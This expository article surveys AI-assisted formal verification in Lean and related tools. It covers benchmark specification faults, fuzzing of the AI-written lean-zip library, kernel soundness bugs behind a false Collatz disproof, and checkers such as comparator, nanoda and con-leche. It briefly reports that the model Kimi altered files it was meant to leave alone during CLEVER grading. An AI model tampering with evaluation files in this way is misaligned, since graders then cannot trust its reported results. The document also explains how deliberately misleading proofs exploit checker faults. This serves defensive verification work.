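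The researchers examined the other 38 by hand. They traced 16 to faults in the reference and three to ambiguous descriptions. In 14 cases the preconditions differed slightly but acceptably. Two of the generated specifications were stricter than the task required, and three were wrong. A grader that treated a missing equivalence proof as a wrong specification would have rejected all 38, though at most five should have been rejected.

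### Later results on the same theorems

Provers have improved just as much on VERINA's correctness theorems. The table gives the results of three systems on all 189.

| Prover | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, December 2025 | 160 | 23 | 6 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 2026 | 130 | 23 | 36 |
| Eureka, November 2026 | 188 | 1 | 0 |

*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service of the same name, built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody can prove a false statement, so at least 22 of the 23 statements that Aristotle refuted must have changed before Eureka's run. Feng and colleagues submitted 16 faults to VERINA's developers and report that the developers had addressed 15 of them. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger Lean projects, has a formal procedure for using machine-checked refutations to correct its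 tasks.

Eureka's first runs proved 169 of the theorems and failed on 20. It proved 19 of these after restarts from saved work. The last theorem was false because it lacked a necessary precondition. So 19 of the 20 initial failures came from the proof search, one from the specification, and none from the program. Programs written by models would be wrong more often, since VERINA's developers had already reviewed and tested the reference programs used here.

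The time limit affects the grades too. Eureka needed more than 30 minutes in total for over a third of the VERINA tasks, so a grader with a half-hour limit would have left those undecided.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with programs written by their AI system, LeetProof, which had a budget of $5 for each of 50 programming problems. It wrote and fully proved programs for 28 problems, left the proofs incomplete for 18, and produced no acceptable program for four. They report that all 18 incomplete proofs could be finished with more work. These programs had already passed random tests, which probably removed many wrong ones.

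A correct program may also be written in a way that makes the proof hard to find. *P³* (2026) compared two ways for an agent to write both the program and the proof for VERINA tasks. Using Gemini 3 Pro, the agent solved 60.8% of the tasks when it wrote the program first and then the proof, and 72.0% when it planned both together.

Failing to refute a theorem is no more conclusive than failing to prove it. On another benchmark, about random processes, Eureka left 96 theorems unproved. Ganguly and colleagues then spent an hour searching for a refutation of each and found only two. The other 94 may be true but hard to prove, or false with refutations that the search missed.

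### Testing a specification before proving anything

LeetProof tests each specification before it writes any code. A language model writes the specification and about ten examples, each with an input and its intended output. For every example, the system makes three checks:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The input and the intended output satisfy the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input.

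For the third check, the system tries random outputs and small changes to the intended one. It flips true to false, changes a number slightly, or inserts or deletes a list element. With the two-clause specification of `larger` and the inputs 2 and 3, changing the intended output from 3 to 4 would expose the missing clause, since 4 is also at least as large as both inputs.

Feng and colleagues describe a task in which a program must return true exactly when an array is sorted, apart from a possible rotation. The draft postcondition stated that if the result is true, the array has this property. It should have stated that the result is true if and only if the array has the property. The third check showed that for the array [1, 2, 3], false satisfied the postcondition as well as the intended result, true. As with CLEVER's palindrome specification, a program that always returned false would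 have satisfied it.

(The paper uses "soundness" and "completeness" the other way round from VERINA. There, a sound specification accepts every intended output and a complete one rejects all others.)

Feng and colleagues also ran these checks on the reference specifications of existing benchmarks. They found 13 faults in VERINA after nine minutes of testing on a laptop, and three more using Aristotle, whose equivalence proofs took about eight hours. Of the 16 faulty postconditions, 12 were too weak and four were wrong in some other way. In CLEVER, they found 18 faulty problems through testing, 16 of which had postconditions that were too weak.

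The later audit of CLEVER by Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty references, including some that property-based testing had missed. One is the reference for problem 152, which is impossible to satisfy when its two lists have different lengths. Examples with lists of equal length would not reveal this. The three wrong specifications that LeetProof wrote for VERINA similarly passed because each imposed an extra limit that all its examples met.

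The third check can also raise false alarms, because it assumes each input has only one right output. LeetProof's list of weak specifications includes CLEVER's problem 30, whose reference specification lets a program return the positive numbers of a list in any order. Sosso and colleagues accepted that reading as valid.

### When to stop repairing a proof

An agent that writes its own program, specification and proof has to decide what to change when the proof fails. CLEVER's 2025 procedure never went back to an earlier piece, but Fang and Xiong used Rocq to build a system that does. One agent turns the user's requirements into a plan and asks the user about any choice the requirements leave open. A coding agent writes the types and functions, and a proving agent writes the theorems and their proofs.

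A type error goes back to the coding agent. Rocq's message identifies the faulty definition and the type it should have, so the agent usually has to change only one term. If a function has the right type but computes the wrong result, the problem appears only when the proving agent can't complete a proof about it.

Fang and Xiong's example is the processor instruction JALR, which jumps to an address computed from a stored number and an offset. The processor sets the last binary digit of the address to 0, and one theorem states that the resulting address is always even. If the function left out that step, the proof would get stuck on a goal that is false for odd addresses, and no change to the proof could fix that.

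At first, the system treats an unfinished proof as a problem with the proof. The proving agent receives the error and the remaining goals, and revises its tactics. After a fixed number of failed repairs, it compares the theorem statement, the function and the types with the original requirement. It rewrites any that deviate before attempting another proof. If all look right, it starts a new proof from scratch. If that also fails, the system gives the user the unsolved goal, the latest proof attempt and the function, and asks for help.

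This is a reasonable way to handle an undecided result, because repeated failure leads to a review of every piece without assuming which one is wrong. The review depends on a language model's judgment, though. LeetProof also runs random tests on its programs before trying to prove them, so it can sometimes find a counterexample and avoid wasted proof attempts.

An error in a program is certain to make its proof fail only if the theorems rule out that error, and the system that writes the program also writes the theorems. Fang and Xiong's argument that a program with an error cannot pass is therefore true only of the errors that the theorems rule out.

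They tested the system by having it write a program that simulates a simple RISC-V processor with 47 instructions. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system finished within 30 minutes without human help and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a separate tool translated into 2,848 lines of C++. The finished program passed 265 tests written by a language model and ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without crashing or hanging. This kind of run checks for crashes, not wrong results, so the tests and proofs are the main evidence that the instructions work correctly. The paper covers a single run and does not include how often the agents had to re-examine a statement or function.

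### Visible goals and solver timeouts

Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. In Dafny and in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, the programmer adds preconditions, postconditions and other annotations to the code. The tool turns them into logical conditions and passes these to a solver, a program that searches for a proof, so the programmer doesn't write out the proof steps.

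The Dafny run produced 2,070 lines of code but did not finish verification in 30 minutes. When the solver timed out, it gave no useful information about the cause, and the agent kept trying new conditions that also timed out. In Rocq, a failed tactic left the agent a specific goal to work on. Each tool was run only once, so the difference could partly be luck.

Li and colleagues give the same reason for choosing Lean for Goedel-Code-Prover. When a condition fails in Dafny or Verus, the solver typically returns a generic counterexample or a timeout, whereas Lean shows the remaining goal, the assumptions and a detailed error message. They compare the three languages on AlgoVeri, a benchmark that states the same 77 tasks in each. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Goedel-Code-Prover solved 62.3% in Lean.

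The results for Gemini 3 Flash show that visible goals alone don't make Lean easier. The automatic solvers do work that a model using Lean has to do itself. Goedel-Code-Prover did much better with a long search that breaks a theorem into lemmas and revises each proof after an error. But the comparison is uneven, because the two systems were allowed different amounts of computation and Goedel-Code-Prover started from finished programs. Eureka has since solved all 77 tasks in Lean, writing the programs as well as the proofs.

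In VERINA, Ye and colleagues tested the feedback more directly by comparing revision, in which a model sees Lean's error messages and revises its proof, with the same number of independent attempts. Revision worked better for both general-purpose models and specialized provers. On the easier tasks, o4-mini's success rate rose from 7.4% with one attempt to 22.2% after 64 rounds of revision, but on the harder ones it rose only from 1.2% to 6.2%.

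*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents working in Lean have proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark with published Verus proofs. The median proof took three minutes, and proofs cost about a dollar each. The paper credits Lean's feedback, though better models probably also contributed.

### Checking solutions written in prose

The same uncertainty arises when a model solves a mathematics problem in ordinary language and a second model translates the solution into Lean. In *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions*, Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues (2026) have the first model write its solution as a series of small lemmas. The second translates each lemma into Lean, a third tries to prove it, and a script links the lemmas into a complete proof.

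The automatic version rejects a solution if a translation does not compile or a lemma remains unproved, so a rejection can mean either that the solution is wrong or that the system could not check it. In an early test with 50 correct and 150 incorrect or poorly explained solutions, the system accepted 43 of the correct ones and none of the others. When a person corrected the translations and helped with the proofs, it accepted all 50 correct ones. A language model that simply judged the solutions also accepted all 50, but it accepted 85 of the others too.

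On a larger set of 150 problems, 98.4% of the solutions that the automatic version accepted were correct, but it accepted only 60.9% of the correct solutions. Its overall accuracy was 84.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five rejected solutions was correct.

Lean can also accept a bad solution. If a problem is easy enough, Lean's automation may prove the final statement even though the written argument is confused. On ten very easy problems, only 82.2% of the accepted solutions were correct. In such cases, Lean has correctly verified the theorem but has not checked the model's written reasoning.

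## lean-zip: faults found in a program with machine-checked proofs

In software larger than a single function, a theorem can be true, faithful and fully proved, and still cover only part of what people run. This happened with lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents wrote, along with its proofs, in early 2026. In April a researcher found two serious faults in the compiled program, and neither contradicted the proofs.

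### What the theorems cover

lean-zip began as an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes how it was made. Anthropic's Claude, with no special training for theorem proving, wrote a Lean version of zlib, a C library that a great many programs use for compression. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it.

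The main theorem is about two functions, `ZlibEncode.compress` and `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle`. With the names shortened, it reads:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `.ok data` means that decompression succeeds and returns `data`. Compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) therefore always gives back the original. De Moura attributes this limit to how Claude built the proof, which used a cap on the number of steps. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean FRO presented a version without the fixed limit, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size. Claude also proved round-trip theorems for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compressed format inside both zlib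 and gzip files.

Senjak (2018) had already proved in Rocq that a DEFLATE compressor and decompressor are inverses. That work also formalized the DEFLATE standard itself, which matters because a round trip is a fairly weak requirement. Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy it, although they compress nothing and no other program could read their output as a zlib file. Hacker News user akoboldfrying pointed out that the round-trip theorem also places no requirement on how a decompressor handles data that the compressor never produced.

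The library also does much more than the theorems cover. The project's page, kim-em's *lean-zip*, lists support for ZIP and tar archives, for data too large to fit in memory, and for Zstandard, another compression format. A user of the compiled program relies on several kinds of code:

| Part of the software | What supports it |
|---|---|
| zlib, gzip and DEFLATE functions written in Lean | Round-trip theorems and tests |
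| ZIP archive reader, written in Lean | No theorems |
| Zstandard, and an alternative set of zlib functions | Existing C libraries |
| Memory management and file reading | Lean's runtime, written in C++ |
| Translation into machine code | Lean's compiler and a C compiler |

### Nineteen hours of fuzzing

Kiran Gopinathan, who works on programming languages, described fuzzing lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

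Gopinathan removed the theorems, specifications and documentation before having Claude test the program. An agent that knew about the proofs might have assumed there was nothing to find and given up early. Gopinathan also removed the connections to C compression libraries and described what was left as purely verified code, although it still included the ZIP reader.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They tested compression, decompression of gzip and raw DEFLATE data, and extraction of ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. The main tool, AFL++, alters sample files and keeps the alterations that make the program run new code. Claude also built versions of the program with extra checks for memory errors, and wrote 48 test files by hand, based on known vulnerabilities in zlib.

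The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, or about 1,500 times a second. Four inputs crashed it, and Gopinathan described two underlying faults.

### The archive reader: a missing specification

A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip's archive reader used this number to request memory without first comparing it with the size of the archive. A false size could make the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. Anyone able to send archives to a service that uses the reader could therefore shut it down, which is a denial-of-service attack. The `unzip` program checks the size first and does not crash.

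The crash did not contradict any theorem because the module that reads archives had no theorems. To rule it out, someone would have had to think of a requirement such as "never request more data than the archive contains" and prove that the reader meets it. A round-trip theorem for archives, the most obvious one to add, would not have ruled out the crash because it would cover only archives that lean-zip had written itself, and those should contain the right sizes.

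### The runtime and the compiler: faults in the trusted base

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To work out how much space a sequence of bytes needed, the runtime added the size of a short header to the number of bytes. If the sum exceeded the largest number the computer could store for it, it wrapped around to a small one, as a two-digit counter goes from 99 to 00. The runtime therefore set aside only a few bytes for an extremely large request. The program could then write past the end of that space and overwrite other data. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of error, called a heap buffer overflow, to take control of a program.

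The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. lean-zip's archive reader lacked a check, which let an impossible size reach the runtime. Adding that check would have prevented both problems in lean-zip, but other Lean programs that passed on sizes from untrusted files would still have been at risk.

Proofs about lean-zip could not reveal the overflow because Lean's logic treats an array as a mathematical object, which takes up no memory. Gopinathan wrote that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime, and the Hacker News user seanhunter objected that most theorems do not depend on it. The objection is right about the round-trip theorem, which is equally true with the faulty runtime and the repaired one. But the compiled program behaves as the theorem describes only if the runtime works. (Errors in the kernel are more serious for proofs, because they can let Lean accept a false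 theorem.)

Lean's developers fixed the runtime within days. The release notes for Lean 4.29.1 and Lean 4.28.1, both dated April 14, 2026, describe the fix and additional overflow checks wherever the runtime allocates memory. Similar mistakes should now crash a program instead of corrupting its memory. A request for an impossible amount of memory now produces an out-of-memory error, so the archive reader still needs its own check to avoid failing when an archive gives a false size. Gopinathan reported no fix for the reader.

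Lean's compiler has had faults too. In *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (2025), Geoffrey Irving reported that compiled code calculated 0 − 1 as 1 for 64-bit whole numbers. These numbers also wrap around, so the right answer is the largest of them, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and Lean could prove this. Unit tests in one of Irving's libraries caught the error. Henrik Böving, who fixed it, suggested fuzzing that part of the compiler.

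Two months later, *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) described a mismatch between the definition and the compiled version of a standard function that combines the elements of an array. When Lean compiles a program, it replaces the definition with a faster version, and nobody had proved that the two agree. For the sum of [1, 2, 3] up to position 5, which is past the end, the definition gives 6, but the compiled version gave 0. After a first repair, Claude Code found that the new version could crash.

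Developers can change which tools they must trust. SampCert, which generates the random noise used to protect privacy in data analysis, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs in an Amazon service. According to the Lean FRO talk, a custom tool translates SampCert's code for deployment, so users must trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

### What the fuzzers did not find

The fuzzers found no case where the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip read or wrote outside an array, used memory after releasing it, or performed an operation whose result C leaves undefined. C programs that handle compressed files have had such errors for decades. Gopinathan considered their absence the more remarkable result and compared it with a 2011 study of C compilers. In that study, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unproved front end of CompCert, a compiler with machine-checked proofs,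 but none in its proved optimization steps.

The theorems explain only part of lean-zip's result. No theorems covered the archive reader, and it had no memory errors of its own either. Lean prevents many such errors in any program, because it manages memory automatically and normally requires either a proof that an array position exists or a check while the program runs. Some of the 105 million runs tested the archive code, so the proved functions received fewer than that.

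The Hacker News user davesque noted that a counterexample to the theorem would be data that lean-zip compressed and then failed to restore. Gopinathan's post does not describe a search for such data. The proof is still the best evidence that decompression restores the original data.

### The dispute over the headline

On April 14 a user named bumbledraven (2026) posted the article to Hacker News under the title *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. Much of the discussion was about whether that title was fair.

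Critics read the title as an announcement that Lean had accepted a bad proof. The user ctmnt objected that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proved code and admitted this at the end of the article. Another commenter compared the title to finding a bug in a file that a test suite never covered and then announcing that the suite had "proved" there were no bugs. Others argued that a bug in the Java runtime is not a bug in every Java program. One pointed out that developers could fix the runtime and the archive reader without changing the existing proofs.

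Gopinathan replied that the whole compiled program was a fair target. People who lose their bitcoins to a buffer overflow will care little that the bug was in the runtime, especially if the software was advertised as proved free of bugs. Gopinathan added that the archive reader is part of lean-zip itself, and that most users would call a program that crashes buggy.

Lean's developers had encouraged a broad reading of the result. De Moura's article includes the exact theorem and explains its size limit. But his slides for a March 30 talk, about two weeks before Gopinathan's post, describe the code as proved correct and add, "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That is true of data given to the compressor, up to the size limit, but not of files given to the archive reader. His slides for a May 8 talk still describe the code as proved correct, though they also specify "round-trip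 correctness".

The critics are right that the title suggests a faulty proof, but Gopinathan did find a bug in the program, since the archive reader is part of it. The inaccurate half of the title is "Lean proved this program correct", and de Moura had made nearly the same claim. Naming the two functions and the round-trip property would have avoided most of the argument.

### Testing around a proof

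De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, and lean-zip suggests a way to divide the work between them. Testers can see from the theorem statements which functions are covered and begin with the code that no theorem covers, where code that reads untrusted files should come first.

The proved functions need tests too. If lean-zip's round trip on generated data under the size limit returns different data, and the proof is valid, the definitions of the two functions cannot be at fault, so the tester can look for the problem in the compiler, the runtime or the hardware. Irving's unit tests caught this kind of fault, where compiled code gave a wrong result even though its definition was right.

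The Hacker News user ajaystream proposed that a program also check its theorem's preconditions while it runs, so that users can see when the proof doesn't apply. With lean-zip's original theorem, the program could warn the user before it compresses a file of a gigabyte or more.

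## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker

The runtime fault in lean-zip left the round-trip theorem true, but a fault in Lean's kernel can lead Lean to accept an invalid proof. This happened publicly in July 2026 with a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the then-open claim that every Collatz sequence reaches 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan, who had fuzzed lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

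Every statement follows from `False`, so Kumar could have used the same fault to "prove" the conjecture. The file therefore gave no information about Collatz sequences.

### An argument the kernel never checked

The fault was in the way the kernel handles inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists every way to build its members, as the three rules for `IsFib` do. In this example, each node of a tree holds a number and a list of smaller trees:

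```lean
inductive Tree
  | node : Nat → List Tree → Tree
```

`Tree` is a nested inductive type because its definition mentions it inside another type, `List`. To check a definition like this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that replaces `List Tree`.

The replacement can lose information. Some types have a phantom parameter, which does not appear in the data their members store. For example, a type of measurements might have a parameter for the unit, meters or feet, while each measurement stores only a number. If such a type appears in a nested definition, the argument for its phantom parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it did not check that argument. An ill-typed argument there (one that breaks the typing rules) could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

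The elaborator does check these arguments, so ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault. But Lean allows metaprogramming, in which a file contains programs that build definitions and proofs. Such a program can bypass the elaborator and send a definition to the kernel.

Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. In Lean's design, nobody has to trust the elaborator, so the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself.

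De Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Developers can correct a mistake in one function within hours, but a contradiction in the logic would put every Lean proof in doubt. Lean's logic belongs to a family called the calculus of inductive constructions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a 1997 result by B. Werner, who showed how to translate one member of this family into standard set theory with extra axioms for very large sets. A contradiction in that system would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory. Hales, who led the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, considers this some reassurance for mathematicians, but Werner's result does not protect against programming mistakes.

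### How the proof passed nanoda

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, independently of Lean's official kernel, which is written in C++. nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but when a term extracted one component of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Kumar's proof exploited both faults by using an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted as the argument that the official kernel skipped.

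Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof passed only because the version of nanoda that checked it was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find faults like these.

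De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a separate fault in each program. This is true, but it protects less well against an adversary than against honest mistakes. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated faults at once, but an adversary who knows about both can combine them.

A checker also adds less protection if it copies the official kernel. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz fault too, because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official code. Carneiro is proving that lean4lean follows Lean's logic, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that completing this part of the proof would have exposed the fault.

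### Lean's four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Each catches something that the previous one misses.

| Check | What it catches in addition | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, honest mistakes in tactics | The imported libraries and their axioms |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` and added axioms anywhere the theorem depends on them | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
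| Replay with `lean4checker` | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Lean's compiled files, and that no code has tampered with the computer or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator with several kernels | Deliberately misleading proofs, faults that the kernels do not all share | The trusted statement file, Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator itself |

The first two checks are enough when no one is trying to cheat. But a metaprogram can defeat them by adding a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. To catch this, `lean4checker` reruns the kernel on the definitions and proofs that Lean stored when it built the project.

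Replay can also miss errors, because `lean4checker` does not validate the format of the stored files. A thread in the Lean users' Zulip Chat Archive describes a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that contained a malformed number and passed the replay. Comparator first converts the proof to text, so it rejected this one. Building a malicious project can also compromise the computer, after which checks run on that computer are unreliable.

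### How comparator works

Comparator starts from a file that the submitter can't change. For the larger-of-two task, this file, called the challenge, could look like this:

```lean
def LargerSpec (a b r : Int) : Prop :=
  r ≥ a ∧ r ≥ b ∧ (r = a ∨ r = b)

def larger (a b : Int) : Int := sorry

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    LargerSpec a b (larger a b) := sorry
```

The grader writes the specification and the theorem statement, and puts `sorry` wherever the submitter has to supply something. Everything the file imports must be trustworthy too. The submitter, who may be an AI model, then provides a solution file with the same theorem, a program and a proof. Comparator handles it as follows:

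1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents the submitter's code from affecting the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the finished definitions and proofs as data. The remaining steps take place outside the sandbox and do not run any of the submitter's code.
3. It compares the theorem statements with those in the challenge, including every definition they use directly or indirectly.
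4. It lists the axioms behind each proof and rejects any that the grader has not permitted.
5. It has each of the chosen kernels check the proofs.

The submission that dropped a clause from `LargerSpec` compiled without a warning, but comparator would reject it in step 3 because its definition differs from the one in the challenge. Step 4 would catch the submissions that used `sorry` or declared the correctness of `larger` as an axiom. CLEVER's auditors had to build a similar comparison after Kimi changed parts of the files it was supposed to leave alone.

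None of these steps ensures that the challenge is faithful. If the grader had left out the clause, comparator would accept the program that returns |a| + |b|.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz fault could also get past comparator. A proof that used the fault could have the right statement and no forbidden axioms. The ill-typed argument was part of the exported data, so the official kernel made the same mistake when it checked the export. Only a different kernel in step 5 could reject the proof, and the old nanoda did not. The developers have since made nanoda a default part of comparator's public website, and they follow nanoda's updates daily. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual now recommends running comparator with the `--paranoid` option, which uses several independently written kernels.

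### Other faults found in 2026

The Collatz fault was one of many that people found that summer, often with AI help. Not all of them were in the kernel, and different checks expose them.

| Fault | Where it was | What exposes a proof that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in Lean 4.32.1 | Kernel | Comparator |
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Kernel | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Remembered equalities | Kernel | nanoda |
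| Data taken out of a proof | Kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Overflow in a counter | Lean's runtime | nanoda |
| Wrong results for very large numbers | GMP, a C library | A kernel that does not use GMP |
| Mismatch in a text function | The function's compiled version | `#print axioms` |

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first of these with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out on July 22, three days before Kumar's disproof. A malicious program could exploit the fault only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Comparator runs the program and the kernel in separate processes, so its users were safe from this fault.

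After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 kernel changes from this period, including fixes for the mistakes he found. Two of them corrected faults, including the Collatz one, that could make comparator give a wrong result if it used only the official kernel. The other ten either added precautions or fixed faults that did not affect comparator. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes found in Selsam's first search.

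Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find a fault in how the kernel decides whether two terms count as equal. The kernel's method misses some equalities, so it may find that A equals B and B equals C but fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel also stored earlier results and grouped equal terms together, which linked A with C. The answer could therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used this fault to build two different proofs of `False`, and that nanoda rejected both.

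The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean's checkers, includes an example of this fault. According to its *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the kernel used the remembered groups only when two terms had the same hash, a short number computed from a term. The example therefore contains terms whose hashes match at one stage of the check but not at another. The official kernel accepted the example in Lean 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. The fixed kernel remembers only the results for exact pairs of terms.

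Another fault is more worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker, because nanoda accepted the same false proof. Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as equal. A proof of "p or q" records which side it proves, and if a program could read this record, two equal proofs could produce different results. Lean therefore forbids taking data out of a proof. In some cases the kernel did not identify a proof as such, so it did not apply the rule. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this fault.

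Two faults in the supporting software could also lead to false theorems. Lean's runtime counts how many places refer to each piece of data, and on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory this count could overflow. An attacker could then corrupt the kernel's memory and get it to accept `False`. The overflow did not affect nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime. Older versions of GMP, which Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers, could give wrong results in rare cases.

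Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* also relies on a fault outside the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security company, was testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer when it found a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean has an option to accept the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof. By combining such a step with an ordinary one, the company derived a contradiction, and from it Fermat's Last Theorem.

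The editor showed the usual check marks beside this theorem. `#print axioms` revealed that the proof depended on Lean's compiler, because Lean records each computation it accepts from the compiler as an additional axiom. Such proofs are also useless to a grader who relies on independent checkers, which have no access to the compiler and so can't confirm the computation.

### Paulson's criticism of large kernels

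Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the Collatz fault reflects a poor design choice in Lean and Rocq, which build inductive types into their kernels. Isabelle instead constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction because the code is outside the kernel. Paulson adds that several past faults in Rocq also came from complex features in its kernel.

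A Hacker News commenter who mostly agreed with Paulson gave the usual reason for the larger kernels. Users of Lean and Rocq want to write programs and prove theorems about them in the same language, so the kernel has to support the features that programs need. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers the worries about nested inductive types exaggerated. Breitner finds the theory behind these types plausible and sees the main risk in the complicated bookkeeping the code requires.

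Still, Breitner has built a tool close to what Paulson recommends, called lean-inductive-models. It constructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results follow the expected rules. It also rejected both of the OpenAI agent's proofs of `False`.

Paulson also doubts the value of storing proofs so that other programs can check them. Isabelle does not need to store proofs, because its programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. On July 30 Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He pointed out that nanoda had not caught the Collatz proof either.

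Cases of this kind appeared almost immediately. Two days later, de Moura's article reported that nanoda had caught all the additional mistakes Selsam had found, and in August nanoda rejected the two OpenAI proofs. The people involved were already looking for faults, so these cases do not show that a second checker would have alerted unsuspecting users. But a grader only needs the second checker to reject the false proof, whether or not anyone already knows why it is false.

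Paulson's own system, Isabelle, has had soundness faults too. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle to users whose main concern is soundness. Candle is a version of HOL Light with a proof that it works correctly.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded with more checkers and better tests. In late November the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. Some are variants of one another, so the checkers are not fully independent. The Arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and a checker can decline tests it does not support. Twenty-seven of the 36, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of the invalid proofs. lean4lean also rejected all 97, but wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. Many of the tests come from known faults, such as the one behind the Collatz disproof, so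 a perfect score does not rule out undiscovered faults.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each term of that type corresponds to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so there can be no proof of `False`. Therefore, if set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can't accept one.

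Breitner first tried a different approach, asking Claude on July 30 to modify nanoda so that it justified each step of every check within set theory. This would have guaranteed individual proofs without requiring a proof about the whole checker. After a few weeks the program could handle a large part of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. con-leche avoids this extra work because its proof covers all future checks. It needs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

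con-leche has a trusted base of its own. Its theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. The compiled program also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which have had faults. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The result, con-ron, runs without Lean's compiler or runtime. A fault in either would be unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust, so a proof that passes both checkers is much less likely to depend on one.

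Lean now includes both programs, along with nanoda and lean4lean. In version 4.35.0 and later, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a whole project with all of them and with a version of the official kernel that has extra protection against memory corruption. Mathematicians soon used con-leche on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

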